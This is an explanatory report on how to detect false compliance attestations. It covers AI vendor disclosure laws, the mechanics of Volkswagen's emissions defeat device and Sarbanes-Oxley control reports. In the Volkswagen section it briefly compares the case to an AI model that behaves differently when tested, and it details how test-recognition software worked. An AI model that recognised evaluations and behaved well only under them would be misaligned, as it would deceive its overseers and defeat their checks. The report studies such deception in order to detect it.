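# Detecting false compliance attestations by AI vendors

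## What do AI vendors attest to, and what makes an attestation false?

A compliance attestation is a signed or published statement by an organisation that it meets a stated requirement. Carmakers attest to exhaust emissions, executives to their company's accounts, and exporters to where their goods will end up. AI vendors, the companies that develop and sell AI models, now attest to what data they trained a model on, which safeguards they run against harmful use, and how the model performed in evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. In most cases, nobody outside the company has examined these statements before regulators, customers and the public read them.

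In self-certification, the regulated party's own attestation is enough, with no prior outside check. In a third-party audit, an outside party examines the claim and reaches its own conclusion. The distinction can blur when a vendor hires an outside laboratory to test a model and then summarises the findings in its own words, because the reader still gets the vendor's statement. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), part of a report on AI by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, borrows a definition of certification that excludes self-certification, because it requires an independent body to state that a system met criteria fixed in advance.

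### When is an attestation false?

Suppose a vendor has promised its customers to screen "all traffic" to a model for requests about biological weapons, and publishes a statement that it does so. The statement does not match what happens on its servers. This mismatch could have arisen in quite different ways.

A company's statement that it filters all traffic may be false or disputed for several reasons. It is a knowing lie if the executive who approved it knew that engineers had switched the filter off to save money. It is reckless if the executive approved it without asking anybody, not knowing it was untrue but having no grounds for thinking it true. It is an honest error if the company tested the filter carefully but missed a configuration fault that let one product bypass it, and a competent test could easily miss that fault. It is stale if it was true in March but stayed on the company's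 website after an unscreened product launched in June. If the filter covers customers but not the company's own staff, the company and its critics may both have the facts right and disagree only about whether the ambiguous term "all traffic" includes staff.

An attestation is false if, when made, it was untrue in a way that mattered. Lies, reckless statements and honest errors all count, because the definition doesn't depend on whether the maker knew. A page that was accurate when published but has since gone out of date does not count, at least until the company signs or publishes the statement again. The dispute over "all traffic" can't be resolved until somebody with authority settles what the words mean, and calling the statement false before then means accepting the critics' reading.

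These distinctions matter for detection because each calls for different evidence. An investigator can use server logs to establish that the filter was off, but needs emails, testimony or an insider to establish what the executive believed. Technical tests, however good, mostly help determine whether an attestation is true, not whether the person making it knew it was false.

Legislators have had to decide which of these cases to punish. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers the most advanced AI models. It forbids a developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. The word "materially" limits the ban to falsehoods that matter. The law also exempts a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A liar does not meet the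 good-faith condition. The executive who asked nobody may have been sincere, but the belief would be hard to call reasonable, so the exemption probably does not apply. An honest error after careful testing should be exempt.

The stale page is harder to classify. It was true when the company published it, and the ban is on making false statements, though a court might find it misleading to leave the page up. SB 53 addresses this problem differently, by requiring large developers to follow their published safety framework and to publish any material change to it within 30 days. A company that stops following its framework can therefore break the law even if it never made a false statement.

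According to The National Law Review, New York's original bill barred only false statements that a developer made "knowingly". The amended version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, drops that word and adopts California's ban, including its good-faith exception. Under the ordinary meaning of "knowingly", this change extends the ban to reckless false statements.

### From exposed cases to a failure rate

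How often are attestations false? The tempting method is to count scandals. Three quantities sit behind any such count:

exposed cases = attestations × prevalence × detection rate

Prevalence is the share of all attestations that are false. The detection rate is the share of false attestations that somebody eventually exposes. Suppose outsiders have exposed 50 of 1,000 attestations as false, and the detection rate is one third. Then about 150 attestations are false (50 ÷ 1/3), including about 100 that nobody has exposed, and prevalence is about 15 percent.

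That example assumes a detection rate, which the count of exposed cases can't confirm. Fifty exposed cases in 1,000 attestations are consistent with 50 false attestations that were all caught, with the 150 just described, or with 500 of which investigators caught one in ten. Prevalence and the detection rate are both unknown, and the count alone can't determine either. It shows only that at least 5 percent of the attestations were false, because the detection rate cannot exceed 100 percent. When detection is poor, the estimate is also very sensitive to small errors in the assumed rate. A detection rate of 10 percent implies 500 false attestations, while a rate of 5 percent implies that all 1,000 were false.

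For the same reason, a rise in exposed cases is ambiguous. Companies may have become less honest, or a new whistleblower reward may have exposed old lies. A regime with no exposed cases may have honest participants or no inspectors. The left-hand side of the equation must count only proven falsehoods, not allegations or claims that nobody checked. If 10 of the 50 cases are accusations that investigation did not support, the estimate drops from 150 to 120.

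Exposed cases also give a skewed picture of the hidden ones. Suppose 60 of the 150 false attestations are crude and 90 are subtle, and that 70 percent of the crude ones but only about 9 percent of the subtle ones are exposed. Then 42 crude cases and 8 subtle ones are exposed, 50 in all, and the overall detection rate is still a third. Anyone studying those 50 cases would conclude that 84 percent of false attestations are crude, when the true figure is 40 percent.

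Auditors could estimate prevalence by checking some attestations at random. If they drew 100 of the 1,000 by lot, examined each thoroughly and found 15 false, they would have an estimate that does not depend on scandals, and they could calculate the detection rate from it. With a sample of 100, however, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 9 to 23 percent, so the true number of false attestations could be between roughly 93 and 233, and the detection rate between about 21 and 54 percent. The method also assumes that auditors can recognise a false attestation when they examine one, which is a large assumption for AI.

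For AI vendors, even the number of attestations is uncertain. Only a few companies train the largest models, but the document that accompanies one new model can contain hundreds of separate claims. An analyst can count that document as one attestation or as hundreds, and the choice greatly changes the failure rate. Most laws requiring such documents are also very new, so there has been little time for anyone to expose false statements.

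### What vendors now have to state

The main American and European requirements, as they stood in early December 2026, differ most in who does the checking.

| Regime and status | Claim | Recipient | Checker | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026 | How the company manages catastrophic risk, that it follows its own framework, and what its risk assessments of each new model found | The public; a state agency receives summaries about internal use | Nobody beforehand; the Attorney General can sue afterwards | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
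| California AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026 | What data the company trained a generative AI system on | The public | Nobody beforehand | None in the act itself |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Much as in SB 53, plus a filed statement of ownership and contacts | The public and a new state office | Nobody beforehand; the office and the Attorney General can act afterwards | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million; $1,000 a day for a false ownership filing |
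| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act, from January 1, 2027 (framework and audit from 2028) | Much as in SB 53, plus an ownership filing | The public, the state emergency agency and the Attorney General | An independent auditor, once a year | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, from December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 | That the system meets the Act's requirements | National authorities | The vendor itself, for most of the uses the Act lists | Up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for misleading the authorities |
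| EU AI Act, general-purpose models, since August 2, 2025 | A summary of the training content | The public | The European Commission, afterwards | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| US federal purchasing rules for language models, since 2025 | That the model meets the government's standards of truthfulness and neutrality | The buying agency | The buying agency | Loss of the contract and the cost of removing the model |
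| White House accord, signed September 29, 2026 | That the company has a safety team and an outside auditor | The administration's AI task force | The auditor the company hires | None |

SB 53 applies to "frontier" models, which are models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must write, publish and follow a framework that describes how they decide whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, what they do if it does, how they protect the model from theft and how they use outside assessors. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, such as a model helping to make a weapon or escaping its developer's control. With each new model, these developers also publish a summary of their risk assessments and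 the results. About every three months, they send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally, which the public has no right to see.

SB 53 bans every frontier developer from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but its penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, and only the Attorney General can sue. A smaller developer that lies about catastrophic risk therefore breaks the law but owes nothing under that clause. A large one owes at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of the lowest annual revenue that qualifies a developer as large.

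Several provisions of SB 53 affect what an outsider can check. Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the full version for five years, so a later investigator should find the original text on file. Employees who assess or manage safety risks may report violations to the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate. Whether SB 53 covers a company at all depends on how much computing it used, which the company itself knows best. The California Legislature seems to have recognised this problem, since it told the state's technology department to favour definitions that parties other than the developer can verify.

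After an amendment, New York's law is nearly the same. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an agreed amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, leaving them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. The amendment also put a new office in charge of running the law, within the state's Department of Financial Services, a financial regulator with the power to make rules. Large developers must file a statement naming their owners and contacts, and the office can fine them $1,000 a day if it is missing or false, according to PolicyRisk, a legislation tracker. That fine applies only to this filing, and the Attorney General handles false statements about safety.

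Of the three states, only Illinois requires an independent audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the act that Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026 as the first state law to make AI developers hire an independent auditor every year. Under the Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor but may not tie the fee to the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer can require that this happen on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor then signs a report on whether the developer has "substantially complied", and the developer publishes it, with redactions, within 30 days.

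Illinois's audits start on January 1, 2028, and California and New York have no equivalent, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois that lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market. So no state audit duty is in operation anywhere in that market yet.

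Training data falls under a separate California law, AB 2013, which covers far more companies because it has no computing or revenue threshold. Since January 1, 2026, developers of generative AI systems that Californians can use have had to post documentation about the data used to train them, including for systems released as far back as 2022. The act requires a high-level summary of where the datasets came from, roughly how large they are, and whether they include copyrighted or personal material. Developers don't have to release the data itself, so readers have nothing to check the summary against. The act also has no penalty clause, which leaves enforcement to the state's general law on unfair business practices.

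The European Union's AI Act uses self-certification more openly than any of the American laws. For most of the "high-risk" uses it lists, such as screening job applicants or scoring borrowers, the provider carries out a conformity assessment by internal control. It checks its own quality system and technical documents against the Act's requirements, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. An outside body must assess some biometric systems, and may have to assess AI in products that already go through outside inspection, such as medical devices. These requirements do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

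Makers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have had to publish a summary of their training content since August 2025, and the EU AI Act gave the European Commission power to fine them from August 2026. The fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, which is, at least on paper, a much larger threat to a large company than a flat million dollars.

American federal agencies impose terms on AI vendors as customers. Executive Order 14319 of July 2025 required them to buy only large language models that meet two standards, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and to make each contract require a vendor that fails to comply to pay the cost of removing the model. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued a memorandum asking vendors for documents such as acceptable-use policies and model cards, which are published fact sheets about a model. "Ideologically neutral"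 is ambiguous, so a vendor could sign sincerely and still be accused of falsehood. A knowingly false statement made to obtain federal money can also lead to a suit under the False Claims Act, which is covered in its own section below.

The newest commitments are voluntary. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the signing, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety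 of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same, but there is no penalty for missing the date (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), after the deadline for hiring auditors.

In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026), who runs the assessment firm Schellman, sees a large loophole in the question of who audits the auditors. Desai has an interest in the answer because Schellman sells accredited AI audits, but the question is fair. The Illinois act at least requires an auditor to have demonstrated competence and no financial stake in the client, and it lets a state official go to court.

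### Why let vendors certify themselves?

California's legislators considered requiring independent audits. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have made developers hire outside auditors, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. An early draft of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed that requirement to meet opponents' concerns, cut the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and added the good-faith exception, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the final hearings.

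The version that survived is based on an idea called "trust but verify", from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which was written by a group of academics and policy experts whom Newsom appointed after the veto. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and publish the evidence for it, because they hold most of the expertise. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims. The larger aim is to produce evidence so that later laws don't have to be based on guesses.

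SB 53 has much more of the trust than of the verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) is a brief by an advocacy group that wanted a stronger law, and its complaint is that SB 53 provides "no systematic way to verify compliance". Enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The statute's text bears this out. The emergency office receives summaries and reviews incident reports, but no clause sends an inspector to a developer or lets the office run its own tests. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues are friendlier to SB 53 and still write that California needs to strengthen its system of evaluation and assessment. (Their group has ties on both sides of the table: one member now works at the emergency office and another, who co-led the 2025 working group, at Anthropic.)

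SB 53 prescribes no particular safety standard, so a company that claims to follow its framework is claiming to meet a standard it wrote itself. The vaguer the framework, the harder it is to make a false statement about it. A commenter on the forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* raised a related worry, that a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk gives companies a reason to avoid the subject. Large developers must still publish transparency reports, but they could leave out frank detail and avoid the subject in interviews and blog posts. Prevalence, as used in the arithmetic above, could then fall because companies say less, with no gain in safety.

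The best argument for self-certification is probably that developers know more about their models than anyone else does, and few outsiders could examine a frontier model competently. Latham & Watkins warns clients that traditional auditors may lack knowledge of AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. But developers' superior knowledge also makes it possible for them to conceal problems. The California working group gives the example of tobacco companies, which knew that smoking causes lung cancer and hid it.

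The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Others object that prior approval causes delay. One group told NTIA that licensing could slow even the correction of errors in products already on sale. This delay is a real drawback of checks before release, but it is little reason to oppose an audit six months afterwards or a random check at any time.

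Engine, which represents start-ups, raised cost in the same federal consultation, warning that compulsory certification would create a "regulatory moat" around established companies. The agency accepted that certifying every AI system would be impractical. That seems right for the millions of small uses of AI, but the objection is much weaker for the state frontier laws, whose main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The industry was also divided, and OpenAI told the agency that it supported registration and licensing requirements for future generations of the most capable models.

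The remaining problem is confidentiality, because a full account of a model's safeguards would help people get around them, and a full account of its training would help competitors. One solution is to publish attestations with redactions. Another, from the Illinois legislators, is to show an auditor the unredacted documents in a room on the developer's premises and limit what the auditor may write down or take away.

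## How did Volkswagen pass emissions tests for years, and what exposed it?

Carmakers vouched for their own products long before AI vendors did. From 2008 to 2015, Volkswagen relied on tests to show that the diesel cars it sold in the United States met the federal limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that form smog and harm the lungs. The cars met the limit in the laboratory, but in normal driving they emitted up to 40 times the limit, according to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the US Environmental Protection Agency's account of the case.

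### How a diesel car got its certificate

A carmaker needed a certificate of conformity from the EPA to sell a new model in the United States. The carmaker ran most of the tests itself and sent in the results, and the EPA repeated some of the tests. In Europe, a national authority approved each type of car, usually based on tests that the carmaker arranged and paid for.

The test took place on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays still. A driver followed a fixed speed profile. The main American profile, FTP-75, lasts about 31 minutes and covers 11 miles at an average of 21 miles per hour. Regulators publish the profile and the permitted laboratory conditions so that anyone can repeat the test fairly. But *How They Did It*, a 2017 study of engine software by Contag, Li and colleagues, points out that a manufacturer then also knows exactly how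 its cars will be tested.

American regulators also required applicants to list and justify every "auxiliary emission control device", according to the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research non-profit (ICCT 2016). The term covers anything that adjusts the emission controls according to conditions such as speed or temperature. That list was another attestation, and a maker could omit a device it wanted to hide. Later checks on cars that had run at least 50,000 miles also used a dynamometer. No American rule required road tests for passenger cars, although heavy-duty engines already had to undergo them.

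Volkswagen had a motive to cheat because feeding exhaust gas back into the engine cuts NOx but produces more soot, which wears out the filter that traps it. New York's attorney general alleged that Volkswagen's filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, when the rules required 120,000.

### How the software recognised the test

A defeat device is a mechanism that makes a product behave better during tests than in ordinary use. Contag and colleagues divide it into two parts: one monitors conditions for signs that no test is under way, and the other changes the car's behaviour when it finds them. The monitoring can be crude as long as it never classifies a test as ordinary driving. If it classifies ordinary driving as a test, the only consequence is that the car runs more cleanly than the maker intended for a few miles.

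Volkswagen's version ran in the engine control unit, the computer that manages the engine, under the innocuous name "acoustic condition". When the engine started, the software checked whether the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil lay within set ranges. If they did, which was usual on the road as well, the car began in test mode. From then on the software compared the distance covered, d, with the time elapsed, t. For each known test it stored two curves, and that test remained a possibility only while

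lower(t) ≤ d ≤ upper(t)

Once the car left the band for a given test, the software ruled out that test for the rest of the trip. After ruling out every test on its list, the software switched to road mode.

The curves first appear in software from May 2007. Early versions covered five profiles, and later versions covered ten. Some Passat software from December 2014 also tracked the steering wheel. It treated a turn of more than 20 degrees lasting about a second as evidence of real driving, because a car being tested on rollers doesn't need to be steered. California's regulator was already investigating Volkswagen by then.

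The result was a single on/off signal that many other parts of the software used to choose between two sets of engine settings. The settings for road driving could change the fuel injection and the amount of exhaust gas returned to the engine. The EPA's notice of violation, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, lists much the same inputs: steering position, speed, running time and air pressure.

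### A road test for $69,000

The first suspicions arose in Europe and concerned diesel cars in general, not Volkswagen in particular. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had found that diesel cars emitted on average four to seven times the NOx limit on the road. ICCT wanted to know how diesels did in the United States, where the limit was much tighter, and hired a laboratory at West Virginia University to test them. The first contact was in November 2012 and the award was $69,387, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), who did the testing.

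Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, reported on three cars, labelled A, B and C. They rented A and C from agencies and got B from a private owner. A and B had the same 2.0-litre engine but different NOx controls. A trapped NOx and periodically purged it, while B injected urea into the exhaust to break it down. C was a larger vehicle that also used urea. They fitted each car with portable instruments and drove it on up to five routes in California. They also drove B from Los Angeles to Seattle and back, about 4,000 kilometres, and its NOx emissions averaged six times the limit.

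The table converts their average NOx measurements into multiples of the American limit, 0.043 grams per kilometre.

| Where | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles highway | 14 | 8 | 1.1 |
| Downtown Los Angeles | 23 | 19 | 1.6 |
| Hills near Los Angeles | 35 | 16 | 9.5 |
| Downtown San Diego | 34 | 16 | Not tested |
| Downtown San Francisco | Not tested | 19 | 1.2 |
| Official cycle in the laboratory | 0.5 | 0.4 | Not tested |

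The downtown Los Angeles figures matter most because that route largely follows the streets on which regulators originally modelled the official cycle. Cars A and B emitted about 20 times the limit there, but half the limit or less when they ran the official cycle in the laboratory. The usual excuse, that real roads are harder than the test, can hardly explain so large a difference. The researchers also checked for fault codes and found none, and they started the road tests with warm engines, which should have kept NOx down.

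The researchers did not accuse anyone of cheating. They suggested explanations for the difference between cars B and C, such as an undersized catalyst or a setting that saved urea, and they limited their conclusions to the three cars. That caution was reasonable because a bad result on one road doesn't prove that a car contains a defeat device. Even car C emitted almost ten times the limit in the hills.

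Certification had missed all this, and not only because Volkswagen controlled its own tests. The laboratory figures in the table come from the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state regulator, which ran the official cycle at its own facility and found that both cars passed comfortably. An independent auditor who only repeated Volkswagen's test would therefore have confirmed a false claim, and the same could happen with an AI model that behaves differently under test. The university's check was also independent, but it took place in ordinary traffic, where there was no test for the software to detect. It also measured tailpipe emissions, so it didn't depend on what Volkswagen had disclosed in its application.

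### From an anomaly to an admission

A road test could show that something was wrong, but not why. CARB investigated the cause. Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the testers, credits the regulator with having "carried the torch" and says serendipity played a major role. The university later confirmed that the two high-emitting cars were Volkswagens in *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015).

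CARB and the EPA demanded an explanation and refused to certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until they got one. That refusal probably mattered more than any measurement, since the company could dispute test results but couldn't sell cars without certificates. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars contained defeat devices. It disclosed a second set of engine settings meant to run only during certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*.

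The EPA issued its notice of violation on September 18, 2015, covering about 482,000 cars with 2.0-litre engines. A second notice in November covered some 3.0-litre models, and Volkswagen then told the agency that all its American 3.0-litre diesels since the 2009 model year had the device. The total came to about 590,000 vehicles. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. Worldwide, the company admitted that 11 million vehicles had the software and has paid more than €32 billion in fines and compensation, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*, a Norwegian report from July 2026.

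So it is settled that Volkswagen's attestations were false and that the company knew it. Establishing what individuals knew took much longer. A court in Braunschweig, Germany, did not convict four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud until May 2025.

About seven years passed between the first American sales of the cars and the notice of violation. Nobody commissioned the road test that exposed them during the first four of those years. The notice came 34 months after first contact and 16 months after the study was published. This kind of fraud had rarely been detected, mainly because hardly anyone was looking for it.

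### Was Volkswagen an exception?

The EPA had been finding defeat devices since the 1970s. From 1991 to 1995, General Motors sold Cadillacs that used a richer fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on, which stopped the engine from stalling but pushed carbon monoxide emissions over the limit. Official tests took place with the air conditioning off. General Motors paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

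After the scandal, the British, German and French governments road-tested almost 150 diesel models. About 90 percent exceeded the NOx limit that they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the limit, according to an article from the University of Michigan. The manufacturers claimed legal exemptions and didn't deny that their emission controls worked less well on the road.

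Cheating is harder to count than excess emissions. Contag and colleagues tried to count it by writing a program that searches firmware, the software stored in an engine control unit, for the paired curves described above. The program analysed 924 firmware images, taking less than two minutes for a typical one. It found a potential defeat device in 406 of them (44 percent), of which 333 had at least one active test profile. The 44 percent figure does not measure the share of cheating in the industry, because the images were Volkswagen Group firmware, many were versions of the same software for the same models, and the program could recognise only Volkswagen's method.

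The researchers manually identified a different mechanism in the Fiat 500X. For the first 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, the software could purge the NOx trap on a schedule labelled "homologation", the industry's word for official approval. After that, only a schedule labelled "real driving" applied, and purges became less frequent. The European test cycle lasts just under 20 minutes. Fiat Chrysler had said in February 2016 that its diesels had no mechanism for detecting a laboratory test. This may have been literally true, because a timer runs the same way on every trip without detecting anything. Contag and colleagues still judged that the mechanism amounted to a defeat device, but their finding is not a court ruling.

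The same West Virginia laboratory later tested five larger Fiat Chrysler diesels (Jeeps and Ram pickups) on rollers and on the road. *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Passenger Cars* (Besch, Chalagalla and Carder) describes the set-up. In 2022 the company's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to conspiring to mislead regulators and customers about such vehicles. Volkswagen was therefore not the only company to deceive regulators, though its device is arguably the most complex known.

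### Where tuning ends and cheating begins

A car can perform worse on the road than in the laboratory without containing anything illegal, because makers can design an engine to do well at the speeds and temperatures of the test and give less attention to other conditions. In Europe, ICCT compared official fuel-use figures with drivers' own records and found a gap of roughly 9 percent for cars from 2001 and about 40 percent by 2015. Much of that gap came from the freedom the test rules left to makers.

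The American fuel ratings, which draw on five test cycles, were much more accurate. Cars A and B averaged about 45 and 44 miles per gallon on highways, against ratings of 39 and 40, and 30 and 27 in cities, against ratings of 29 and 30. Both cars roughly matched their fuel ratings while emitting 20 times the NOx limit. One likely reason is that drivers notice fuel use every time they fill the tank, but almost nobody outside a laboratory could measure NOx.

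American law bans devices that make emission controls less effective in conditions drivers can expect to meet. It makes exceptions for conditions the official test already covers, for starting the engine, for preventing damage or accidents, and for emergency vehicles. European law is worded very similarly, but courts have disagreed about what it means.

The largest British case so far tested the claim that almost every diesel built to the standards of roughly 2009 to 2016 contained a prohibited device, according to One Essex Court's *Landmark judgment in diesel emissions litigation* (2026). About 1.6 million people had sued. The judge, Sara Cockerill, examined 20 sample vehicles from Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Renault, Nissan and Peugeot-Citroën. According to the official summary of the July 2026 ruling, the High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), a prohibited device must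 sense something about the test and be intended to make the emissions controls work better during it. Weaker controls on the road were not enough by themselves to prove that a car had such a device. Both sides agreed that the cars did not have to meet the test limits outside the test.

On that reading, most of the allegations failed. The claimants' law firm, Leigh Day (2026), counts prohibited devices in three of the 20 vehicles, one Mercedes and two Peugeot-Citroëns. The judge added that under a broader definition more devices would have been prohibited, including some in cars from every lead manufacturer. The engineering would be the same under either definition, so the number of "false" certificates depends heavily on how a court reads one clause, much like the dispute over "all traffic" in the previous section.

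The claimants' lawyers called this reading significantly narrower than the one that applies elsewhere in Europe (Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions*, 2026). The High Court refused permission to appeal on October 8, 2026, and the lawyers say they will ask the Court of Appeal directly (Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers*, 2026). In an earlier case brought by 86,000 motorists, another High Court judge ruled that Volkswagen's own software was unlawful (Just Auto's *UK court rules Volkswagen cheated emissions tests*).

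In the July ruling, Cockerill also found that analysis of documents would usually not be enough to show that a device had weakened the emission controls. Test data would help, but they were difficult to interpret, and none of the experts' methods for isolating one setting's effect on NOx was entirely satisfactory. American regulators had avoided most of that argument because of Volkswagen's admission.

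### What regulators changed

One week after its notice to Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would add screening for defeat devices to its compliance checks. Europe had been considering road tests since before the scandal, and from September 2017 it required them for new types of car. Since September 2020, EU law has also required member states to check cars already on the market, and has allowed the European Commission to run its own tests and fine manufacturers. These changes address the two main weaknesses of the old system, which were that software could recognise the test and that cars were hardly ever checked after approval.

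Roadside sensors also measure the exhaust of thousands of passing cars a day, without involving their owners or manufacturers. According to ICCT (2020), more real-world data could reveal undiscovered defeat devices, among other things. Roadside sensors measure each car for only a moment, so they are better at identifying suspicious models than at proving that a model cheats.

The available counts don't show what share of emissions certificates were false. An EPA certificate covers a group of similar cars, so Volkswagen's 590,000 vehicles correspond to far fewer attestations.

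| What the count covers | Out of | Who found it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cars far above the NOx limit on every route | 3 cars | West Virginia University, for ICCT | About 6 years after Volkswagen's first affected sales |
| About 590,000 American vehicles with defeat devices | No total given | CARB and the EPA, with Volkswagen's admission | About 7 years after the first sales |
| About 90 percent of models above the limit on the road | Almost 150 models | British, German and French governments | Only after the scandal broke |
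| 406 firmware images with a potential defeat device | 924 Volkswagen Group images | Contag and colleagues | Up to 8 years after the software's release |
| 3 vehicles with prohibited devices, by the claimants' lawyers' count | 20 sample vehicles | The High Court in London | 9 to 14 years after manufacture |

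## How often are executives' sign-offs on financial controls wrong?

Researchers have come closer to measuring the share of attestations that are false in corporate accounting than in vehicle emissions. American public companies file signed, standardized statements about their accounts every year, and the collapse of one large audit firm let economists estimate how much fraud normally stays hidden.

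The statements follow rules in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron, an energy trader, and WorldCom, a telephone company.

### Who signs what

Section 302 of the act requires the chief executive and the finance chief to certify in every quarterly and annual report that, as far as they know, it contains no materially false statements and fairly presents the company's finances. They also certify that they have told the auditor about serious flaws in the company's controls and any fraud by managers. Section 906 requires a second, shorter certificate. An executive who signs it knowing that the report does not meet the requirements faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if the false certification was wilful.

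Executives certify only that a report is accurate as far as they know. A chief executive whose subordinates have hidden a fraud may therefore sign a true certificate for a report full of false numbers.

Section 404 covers the controls themselves, the procedures that keep errors and theft out of the accounts, such as a rule that whoever orders goods cannot also approve the payment. Section 404(a) requires self-certification: management assesses the controls every year and reports whether they work. Section 404(b) adds a third-party audit, in which the company's outside auditor examines the controls and gives its own opinion. Neither management nor the auditor may call the controls effective if there is a material weakness, a flaw serious enough that a significant misstatement could go unnoticed.

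Many companies need only management's assessment of their controls, not an auditor's opinion. In 2010 Congress exempted companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands from the auditor's opinion, according to *Internal Controls* (2013), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO. *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers* (McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, 2019) explains that in 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, extended the exemption to most companies with under $100 million in revenue. The main argument for exemptions is cost. GAO found that larger companies generally spent more on complying with the act, but that the burden was proportionally heavier for smaller ones.

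Companies do admit to bad controls. For fiscal 2021, 23.7 percent of management reports and 5.8 percent of auditors' opinions were adverse, according to Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures*. Among companies reporting for the first time, more than half of management reports were adverse. The most commonly cited problem was a shortage of qualified accounting staff. Small companies, which tend to have weaker controls, often file only a management report, so the gap between the two rates doesn't show that managers judge controls more harshly than auditors do.

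### What companies had reported before their accounts fell apart

In an adverse report, executives admit that their controls are ineffective, so the false attestations must be among the clean reports. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404*, looked for false attestations among companies that had restated their accounts by publishing corrected figures for an earlier period. They kept the companies whose misstatements they could link to control weaknesses that existed at the time, then read the control reports that had accompanied the original, wrong accounts.

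Rice and Weber found that only 32.4 percent of the companies had reported a material weakness in those original reports, and that the share had fallen over time. The other companies and their auditors had declared the controls effective. Companies were less likely to report their weaknesses if they were larger, needed to raise outside capital, or paid their auditor more for non-audit work. Companies that had recently changed their auditor or management were more likely to report them.

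Rice and Weber sampled only companies whose control weaknesses had led to a restatement, so their two-thirds rate of false control reports does not apply to all companies. The sample leaves out companies whose controls worked and companies whose weaknesses never led to a restatement. The second group may have behaved differently, since a company that admits a weakness may fix it before it does any damage.

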